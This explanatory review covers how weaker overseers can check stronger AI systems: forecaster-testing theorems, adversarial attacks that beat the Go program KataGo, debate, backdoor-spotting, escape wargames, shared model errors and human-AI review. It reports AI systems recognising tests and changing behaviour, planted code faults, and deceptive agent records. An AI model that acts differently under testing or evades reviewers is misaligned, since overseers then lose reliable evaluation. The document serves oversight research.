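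The closer together the forecasts are, the more data this takes. If one forecaster says 40% every month and the other says 30%, the share of months with a rise will still have a standard error of nearly five percentage points after 100 months. After 1,000 months, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the record will almost certainly show which forecast was closer.

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares forecasters by the probability each gave to the full sequence of outcomes. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 50. A forecaster who said 80% every day gave that exact sequence about 15,000 times as high a probability as one who said 50%. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, the other has at most a 5% chance of ending up with a probability 20 times as high, whatever strategy they use. According to Feinberg and Stewart, a false expert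 can be far from the truth on only a limited number of days and still have a good chance of passing this test, and that limit stays the same however long the test lasts.

Both methods work best when one of the forecasters really is an expert, because the overseer relies, as in debate, on one strong system to expose another. If both forecasters are ignorant, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison still selects one of them. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test that two ignorant forecasters can almost never (again in the topological sense) pass together. But true experts can also fail it, and ignorant forecasters can still pass it if they coordinate their random choices. Two AI models from the same company might do this by accident, because similar training can make them give the same wrong answers.

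### Forecasters with limited computing power

Sandroni's theorem guarantees that a suitable random method exists, but using it might take more computing power than anyone has. Fortnow and Vohra use the factoring problem to design a test for which it probably does. The test treats the start of a sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a number, such as 8,633, and the rest as a code for its possible factors. Every forecaster passes unless the rest encodes the right factors, 89 and 97. In that case, the test fails anyone who, after seeing the number, gave those factors less than, say, a 5% chance.

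A true expert fails this test less than 5% of the time, because events with a true probability below 5% happen less than 5% of the time. To be sure of passing on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the right factors of any number at least a 5% chance. Someone could then find the factors by drawing guesses at random from her forecasts, which would take only about 20 attempts on average. She probably can't make such forecasts for very large numbers, though the overseer can still check the factors easily.

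In a stronger version of the test, the weather encodes a conversation between a prover and a verifier. A forecaster who could always pass without knowledge could act as the prover for any problem in PSPACE. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that, for any limit on the forecaster's computing time, there is a test she can't pass without knowledge. Running that test takes more time than she has, so the result is less useful to an overseer with less computing power than the system they check.

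Fortnow and Vohra suggest that Sandroni's theorem therefore has little relevance to practical forecasting programs, but their examples don't quite support this. A forecaster with limited computing power can still use the ten-tally method of passing a calibration test, which takes only a little arithmetic each day. In any real town, the factoring test would pass every forecaster, because the weather doesn't encode factors. The test does suggest that an overseer who can choose the questions should include some whose answers are hard to produce without real ability but easy to check.

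Limited computing power can also work against the overseer, since cryptographers have shown that no efficient tester can detect certain faults planted in a system.

### Testing AI systems

Every forecasting test above requires the overseer to learn what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this is impossible for predictions of when AI will reach human-level general intelligence, a one-time event that had not yet occurred. Forecasters may have good records on short-term questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a particular test by a given year, but calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee calibration on another. The same problem arises when an overseer judges a model on questions with known answers and then relies on it for questions whose answers are unknown.

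The theorems also assume that the test covers the whole period that matters. A forecaster who passes a calibration test over ten years was calibrated for those ten years, even if she knew nothing. Developers often test an AI model before its release and use the results to predict its behaviour afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that a system pursuing its own objectives might recognize a test and change its behaviour accordingly. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 correctly recognized that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave.

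A model like this could pass without a clever random strategy, as long as it could tell tests from real work. Extra test questions would not help if the model recognized them too. An overseer can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the model's real work after release, but only if they can find out whether that work was right.

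## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weaker players

The theorems about forecasters leave open whether weaker testers can find errors in real systems that outperform every human. Weaker testers can find such errors in programs that play the board game Go, and researchers have spent years finding them and trying to remove them.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches possible continuations before choosing a move. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

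### A program trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its network was about 2% the size of KataGo's and started with no training in Go. It played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could run KataGo's network to predict the next reply, but had no access to the network's internal settings. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

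The first attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. KataGo passed when it estimated that it had won, but the scoring rules gave it no points for areas where the attacker still had a few stray stones. Playing without search, it lost 247 of 250 games this way. After its last move in all 250 games, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. Anyone who knew about the attack could have predicted that this estimate was too high.

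The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and repeated the training. The new attacker exploited a different weakness, which KataGo also had without the added rule. The table shows how often this attacker beat KataGo without the rule.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

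KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human once it searches more than about 128 positions. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker's last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more, but the attacker would win most games even at the lowest plausible rate.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every human, but the attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked as a beginner.

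### What KataGo gets wrong

The attacker starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save its stones by capturing the small group inside, which would be obvious to an amateur. Instead it plays elsewhere, often estimating a 99% chance of winning until one move before it loses the whole ring.

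David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that its network learned a local method for evaluating whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings of stones. For example, a method that adds up the empty points along a chain of stones might count the same points again when the chain closes on itself. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

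A later experiment with a different Go program isolated the problem. It compared two small-board positions that differed by one stone, both of which Black was winning. The program gave White about an 80% chance of winning when White had a ring, but under 2% when the changed stone broke it.

More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made a losing move after searching 1,600 continuations. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. They also took five positions from games it had lost while searching a million continuations, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

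Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several other superhuman programs.

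### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the corrected program, the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table includes the May 2023 result for comparison.

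| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, to May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with both attacks, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Same | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
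| Same | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then needs to capture one in return immediately. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. This is the only attack here that doesn't use a ring, and it rarely works when KataGo searches much more deeply.

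For the second defence, the researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. With enough search, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The final attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions. The separate attacker in the table had never played the earlier defenders. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

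The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points on the board, whereas a transformer, the design behind most language models, can directly compare points that are far apart. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play at the level of top professionals, and an attacker beat it 78% of the time. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5% of games against the transformer when it searched 512 positions.

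Researchers now suspect that self-play causes this vulnerability. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which doesn't exploit the mistake. As the transformer and a comparison network trained for longer, they became stronger players but also more vulnerable to the original attacker, so widening the capability gap did not remove the error in this case.

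### Where matters stand in 2026

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a similar attack on a later one. KataGo has continued to train since then, and *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for its May release, announced experimental support for training transformers. Current networks may resist the known attacks, but that would not show they could resist a new attacker trained against them.

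Another team had already combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) and tested the result against the original attacker. According to Tseng and colleagues, the combined network judged ring positions better than an ordinary network of similar size but still got some wrong.

In ordinary play, the best programs remain far ahead of people. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time in a match that year to make the chances roughly equal. He won, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Shin Jin-seo rallies to beat KataGo*. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo program while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

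### What made the discovery possible

The attacker needed a very large number of trial games. It made little progress against KataGo with search for the first few hundred days of computing time on a single graphics processor, then quickly found a method that worked. A tester with less computing time might have stopped before this point and concluded that KataGo had no such weakness.

The attacker also had a clear result to learn from, because the rules of Go decide who won and nobody had to judge whether a strange move was good. The scoring still needed some correction. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging games out to the move limit, where the score might count a losing position as a win. They began to count unfinished games as losses, and later increased the penalty until the attacker stopped dragging games out.

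KataGo also stayed the same from one game to the next, so the attacker could use the same trick thousands of times and improve it a little each time. A person who lost a ring of stones would be careful about rings in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update themselves while an attacker is still learning, which would remove this advantage.

Access to the program mattered most during the search for a weakness. The attacker needed to run KataGo's network, and it practised on weaker versions from KataGo's published history. Once the weakness was known, people could use it against programs they didn't have this access to. Even without changes, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

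AI developers can meet most of these conditions with their own models. They can freeze a copy, question it millions of times and keep earlier versions for practice. A clear result for each trial is the hardest condition to meet for most of the work people want from AI.

### How weak was the attacker?

The attacking program was much weaker than KataGo at Go, but its training took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, and it used KataGo's own network to plan its moves. Human players had practiced against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness.

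People needed far less help to use the weakness than to find it. After studying the attackers' games, Pelrine used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt, with the network searching 4,096 positions per move. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with another version of the ring when the program searched 512 positions per move. He won with the gift attack only when the program did not search ahead, and failed when it searched 256 or 512 positions.

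An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could save the ring almost every time, but knowing when to take over is harder. Tseng and colleagues' standard for a robust program allows for this by having an all-knowing observer pick the moment and an ordinary player then choose the move. Amateurs have no such observer, but since the discovery they have had a simple rule, which is to check any large ring that the opponent is surrounding.

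So a search that needs a lot of resources but little skill at the task can find a rule that weaker overseers can apply themselves. KataGo's case doesn't show that the overseers could have found the rule by studying its games.

### Known attacks fade and new ones appear

Each known attack became less effective. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the ring and gift attacks on the December 2023 network to its training. By May, that ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. Market anomalies also faded after they were published, but by less and over several years.

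But the corrections did not work against the next attack, which used a larger ring. It needed only about a quarter as much additional training as the previous attack, although both started from the same earlier attacker. People see these attacks as one trick, and someone who can defend against one version can defend against nearly all of them. The networks seem to learn each version separately, and the size of the ring and the stones inside it can vary in a great many ways.

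In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers to find new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against them. A developer who wanted to cover every version would use most of their computing power to search for faults. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely, and that finding attacks with less computing power would help.

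### Would a more general system repair the fault?

KataGo is a narrow system that can't read an account of its defeats, work out that they all involve rings, and apply that idea to a ring it has never seen. A more general system might do so after one loss, as people do, or find the fault by testing itself. KataGo's losses therefore don't refute Yudkowsky's argument about efficiency, which is about systems with that broader ability.

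Tseng and colleagues expected Go's narrowness to make the program easier to defend. An attacker has a limited number of legal moves each turn, and the program already trains against an opponent that is trying to win. A general system can fail in many more ways and would also have to notice that something was wrong. KataGo's estimates usually showed no problem until it was too late.

The nine-round experiment automated part of this self-repair, and the final program could still lose to new rings. But the defenders in the experiment learned only from positions and results. They could not state the rule about rings or invent their own examples to practise on, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a system that could do both would repair itself.

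## How often weaker AI overseers catch stronger systems

The program that beat KataGo could practise for about a million games and always learned who had won. A language model checking another model's work usually reads it once and may never learn whether its judgement was right. Researchers measure how well such overseers do by giving them tasks with known answers and withholding the answers.

### Four games and a 400-point gap

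Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play each of four games, sometimes on the overseer's side and sometimes on the opposing side. They used the results to project how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points ahead of it in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two models that argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
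| Mafia | In a group of six, find the player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping from its company | 9.4% |

In the Elo system, the overseer's chance of winning a match is:

1 / (1 + 10ᵈ)

Here d is the opponent's lead divided by 400. A lead of 400 points leaves the overseer a chance of 1/11, or about 9%, and a lead of 200 points leaves about 24%. The formula uses ratings in the game itself, but the 400 points in the table are a gap in general ability, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. How much of that gap carries over to a particular game depends on how much general ability helps each side.

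The projections also cover a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and every check has to succeed. Three checks that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed about 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of checks that gave the best result, so by their estimate a single overseer facing the whole capability gap would do no better.

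Debate's 51.7% is the highest figure but barely better than chance, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The AI models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart, and the projections extend straight lines fitted to the results. The projections leave out the upper plateau in the researchers' own model, where extra ability stops helping. Engels and colleagues had found both this plateau and a lower one in a simple counting game, where AI models stopped improving once they had discovered the perfect strategy.

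The projection for Backdoor Code is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that stronger models' advantage will keep growing. Even the strongest models won little more than 50% of the time against the weakest reviewers. Stronger models won more often because more of the faults they planted worked. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working fault if a stronger model had planted it, so the advantage has to stop growing once every planted fault works. On the other hand, the scoring counted only programs with a planted fault, so a reviewer that called every program suspicious would never have lost.

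### Shared and separate mistakes

An overseer may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A weaker overseer answers the same questions, gets 100 wrong, and flags every answer that differs from its own. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the results should look like this:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
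|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 95 |
| System wrong | 45 | 5 |

The overseer catches 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the system. Now suppose that each model makes as many mistakes as before, but they share 30 of them:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 880 | 70 |
| System wrong | 20 | 30 |

The catch rate falls to 40%, even though neither model has become less accurate. If all 50 of the system's mistakes were among the overseer's 100, the overseer would catch none.

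Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of questions that both models get wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two error rates are p₁ and p₂. The correlation between the models' errors, ρ, is zero in the first table and about 0.38 in the second.

Real models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are probably more plausible than others, which would make even unrelated models agree on them, but an overseer that compares answers misses a shared error either way.

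Kim and colleagues also had the most accurate model from each company mark the other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had itself answered wrong. A weaker overseer that works this way will raise many of its false alarms on questions where the stronger system is right and the overseer is wrong.

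Judges are also biased when they read written answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges and 39 other models, judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

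Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for their accuracy. This is a problem for a company that wants one leading model to check another. The finding is less relevant to weak overseers, because the researchers compared models of similar ability.

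Different mistakes also help when developers train a model on its overseer's answers. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They improved most on tasks where the larger and smaller models had initially made different mistakes. However, the smaller models had the higher average accuracy at the start, so they weren't weaker at these tasks.

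### Choosing a different overseer

Taking the overseer from a different family, meaning a set of related models from one developer, may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

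The overseer's error rate also matters. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, a far larger gap than the difference between families. A company that chose a less accurate overseer because it came from another developer could easily end up with more undetected errors.

It is hard to measure how many errors two models share without an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, so half of all the claims were false. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. In the worst case they measured, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the researchers could prove from contradictions alone that at least 11% were. The method can't detect a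 shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because they then contradict neither themselves nor each other.

A different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause is unclear. Both kinds of judge may have been trained on similar data or read the marking instructions too literally, and some of the apparent errors may be cases where the human markers disagreed.

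### When the size of the gap matters

A second model can check an answer without producing one of its own. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so the second model can read the answer and calculate how probable each word is. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which one model generates the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests an error.

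Gorbett and Jana tested this measure on seven small models. They scored it by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the measure averaged 73%, compared with about 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty.

The gap in accuracy between the two models made no detectable difference on MMLU. Pairs six percentage points apart did as well as pairs 47 points apart. On TriviaQA, which has trivia questions without answer options, the measure scored 78% when the checker was much more accurate than the answering model and 59% when the two were close in accuracy. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a checker needs to know facts the other model doesn't to spot a false answer to an open question.

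In all these pairs, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked. The MMLU result therefore shows that a checker doesn't need to be much stronger than the model it checks, but it doesn't show that a weaker checker can work.

### Criticism instead of a verdict

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weaker model only had to comment on an answer, not judge whether it was right. It might point out, for example, that the answer ignored one of the conditions. The stronger model then revised its answer. Jin and colleagues argue that commenting is easier than labelling, much as a patient may notice that a doctor forgot to ask about allergies without being able to make the diagnosis.

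| Test | Stronger model alone | After criticism from the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| 60 competition mathematics problems | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The weaker model could solve only 40% of the mathematics problems itself, yet the stronger model did slightly better when given the weaker model's comments. The gain was two problems out of 60, so it could be due to chance.

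The large gain in following instructions may have come partly from having a second try, since the experiment did not test the stronger model revising its answer without criticism. The rate at which at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 77.8% without criticism to 90.8% with it. The rate was still 88.0% when the researchers reused comments that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find such comments. On the science questions, harmful comments removed the benefit, and the stronger model scored 83.3%, compared with 83.8% without criticism.

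These tests show that a weaker model's comments can be useful. Jin and colleagues did not measure how well the same model could label the same answers, so we can't tell whether commenting was easier for it than labelling. When they later trained the stronger model on the best comments, they kept only those that led to a correct answer, which required already knowing the correct answers.

### Leaving the logic to a solver

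Another way to help a weak overseer is to give it smaller questions. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to book a trip for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel stay that starts on 15 March. An overseer that reads the whole record at once may confirm that the agent stayed within budget but miss the mismatched dates.

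In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had the model extract individual facts, such as the arrival date, and write the customer's rules in a formal language. A solver, a program that works through logical statements mechanically, then determined whether the facts satisfied the rules.

Qwen models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), served as both agents and judges. For each size of agent, the judges examined 400 records, half of which contained deception, such as made-up results. Without the solver, judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents, but only 62% to 71% of the time about the largest. With the solver, they were right 91% to 96% of the time for every size of agent, and even the smallest judge was right more than 90% of the time about agents ten times its size.

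The researchers used a majority vote of three leading models to decide which records were deceptive, so these percentages measure agreement with those models. A mistake shared by the judge and the three models would count as a success. The percentages also combine caught errors with false alarms.

The method did less well on other tasks, even with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Its accuracy was 72% to 84% on whether agents had behaved safely and 64% to 82% on whether they had followed customers' requirements. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes extracted the wrong fact or misunderstood what the customer wanted, and a solver can't correct either mistake.

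Letting the judge write ordinary code helped much less than the solver did. On the deception test with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, accuracy was 70% to 80% with code and 90% to 97% with the solver. Code can also check that 750 is less than 800, so the solver's advantage may come mainly from dividing the task into simple questions. If so, overseers could get much of that advantage without a solver.

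### Stepping in while the agent works

An overseer that watches an agent at work can prevent a mistake instead of reporting it afterwards. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop where AI agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor could let the agent continue or replace the action with another. It could step in only once per run and did not know whether the run would fail.

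To measure the supervisor's effect, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state before the intervention. They then had the same agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action, and took the difference between the two success rates.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in (of 62) | False alarms (of 25 successful runs) | Effect on failing runs, in percentage points |
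|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | +45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | +43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | +35.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | +32.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | +30.6 |

All five supervisors stepped in during at least 95% of the failing runs, and four of them had false-alarm rates of 12% or less. But even the best raised the success rate by less than half. A supervisor had about 17 chances to step in during an average run. Recognizing that a run was going badly was easier than finding the action that would save it.

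DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the leader. But the agents were small models too, so this did not test a weak overseer against a strong system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had itself produced many of the failing runs, which means it could rescue runs by an agent with the same weaknesses, at least when its only job was to look for problems.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When Canale and Soulis showed it a complete run and told it the run had failed, its correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it usually stepped in early and made the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later.

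### Debate with weaker judges

Early experiments on debate used stories that the judge had not read. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which human debaters could quote from the story. Judges did better when they heard two debaters than when they heard one adviser who argued for a wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters. They also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning.

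The AI judge in Khan and colleagues' work believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, which exaggerated the benefit of debate. A later experiment with a better-calibrated judge still favoured debate. But in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks and found that debate did not help with exam questions that had no accompanying text to quote. The debaters in the story experiments could supply information that the judge didn't have, whereas a judge given an exam question has already seen everything there is to quote.

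Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this harder case in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. One model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a copy of the model acted as critic, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The table compares debate with letting the judge hear only the defence. The last column uses macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers.

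| Debater and judge | Problems each could solve alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% and 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% and 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The size of the gap between judge and debater does not explain the results. Debate helped the Gemini judge, which was 50 percentage points behind its debater, but not the gpt-oss judge, which was only nine points behind. It also wasn't enough for the debater to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairs.

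Judges who saw only the critic's first message did as well as those who read the whole debate, and reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent review may therefore give most of the benefit with less computation, although longer debates could still be useful for training.

The explanation is based on only five pairs and could be wrong. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also shrank when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. All the problems had answers a program could check, so Elasky and colleagues don't yet know whether debate would help in the same way with less clear-cut work, such as research proposals.

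### What separates high catch rates from low ones

In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge sometimes failed to act on a correct objection. In one debate, the critic correctly said that a program would fail if its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly stated that the code had a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program.

Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges had done their own checking when they reached a correct verdict. In debates, the three successful judges had done so at least 91% of the time, compared with 53% for the small Qwen judge and 31% for the gpt-oss judge. Those two had checked more often when there was no critic, at 67% and 82% respectively. They seem to have relied on the critic's message instead of looking at the program.

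When debate worked, the critic often gave the judge something small to test. In one case, a program had to decide whether a branching diagram with a given number of points could have a given total. The judge at first accepted the program after trying the examples that came with the problem. The critic then suggested three points and a total of three, which is impossible because the smallest total for three points is five. The judge worked through that case, found that the program got it wrong, and changed its verdict.

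Gorbett and Jana also found that checkers did better on school mathematics problems when they solved the problems themselves. Having the checker solve the problem and compare the two answers scored 90% on their scale. Asking it whether an answer was right scored 60%, and measuring how low a probability it assigned to the words scored 62%. On MMLU, solving the question scored about the same as measuring word probabilities, perhaps because picking an option involves less work that could expose a mistake. These figures come from pairs in which the checker was the more accurate model, and a weaker checker would often get the mathematics wrong itself.

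Effort may explain some of the differences between supervisors in the simulated shop. The two best averaged about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (words or parts of words) before each decision, while the other three averaged fewer than 1,800. In the task of explaining failed runs, letting Claude Haiku 5.5 reason for longer increased its effect from 32.3 to 47.4 points. But GPT-6.1 Sol improved by only 4.5 points with about 12 times as much reasoning, which could be due to chance.

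More reasoning can't supply a fact the overseer never learned. In one pair of models tested on TriviaQA, the checker was only one percentage point more accurate than the answering model. Flagging errors by how improbable the checker rated each answer scored 42%, worse than guessing. An overseer that lacks the fact needs to look it up or pass the question to someone who knows it.

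## Human reviewers, false alarms and the cost of review

When one AI model flags another's work, a person usually has to decide whether the flag is right. That person may be less accurate than either model but can still be useful if their mistakes differ from the models'.

### People with and without AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a chatbot is lying or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and elsewhere.

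The 416 participants gave 35,613 judgements, nine for each question. Three of the nine came from people working alone, and three from people who saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with a short reason for each. The other three came from people helped by Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers to them. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's verdict.

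Groups working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were also right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, that share fell to 20.6%, but the groups' overall accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.7%. The table applies the study's percentages to 1,000 questions to show how both can be true.

| | Right where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | Total right |
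|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 545 | 72 | 617 |

The suggestions drew people towards Sonnet's answers, which gained them 47 right answers and lost them 55. The total number of right answers hardly changed, but the number of times people corrected Sonnet, which is an overseer's job, fell by more than 40%.

People with suggestions also replaced fewer of Sonnet's right answers with wrong ones, 108 instead of 155, so they might just have become less suspicious. But their disagreements with Sonnet became less reliable. When only the person or only Sonnet was right, the person was right 45% of the time without suggestions and 40% of the time with them.

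Gemini's help had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people's accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

In one case, participants had to pick which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. All three people working alone chose correctly. Sonnet's objection was that the correct reply ended with an out-of-place question about a movie, and all three people who read this objection chose the other reply. The movie question may have made sense in the earlier conversation, which participants did not see.

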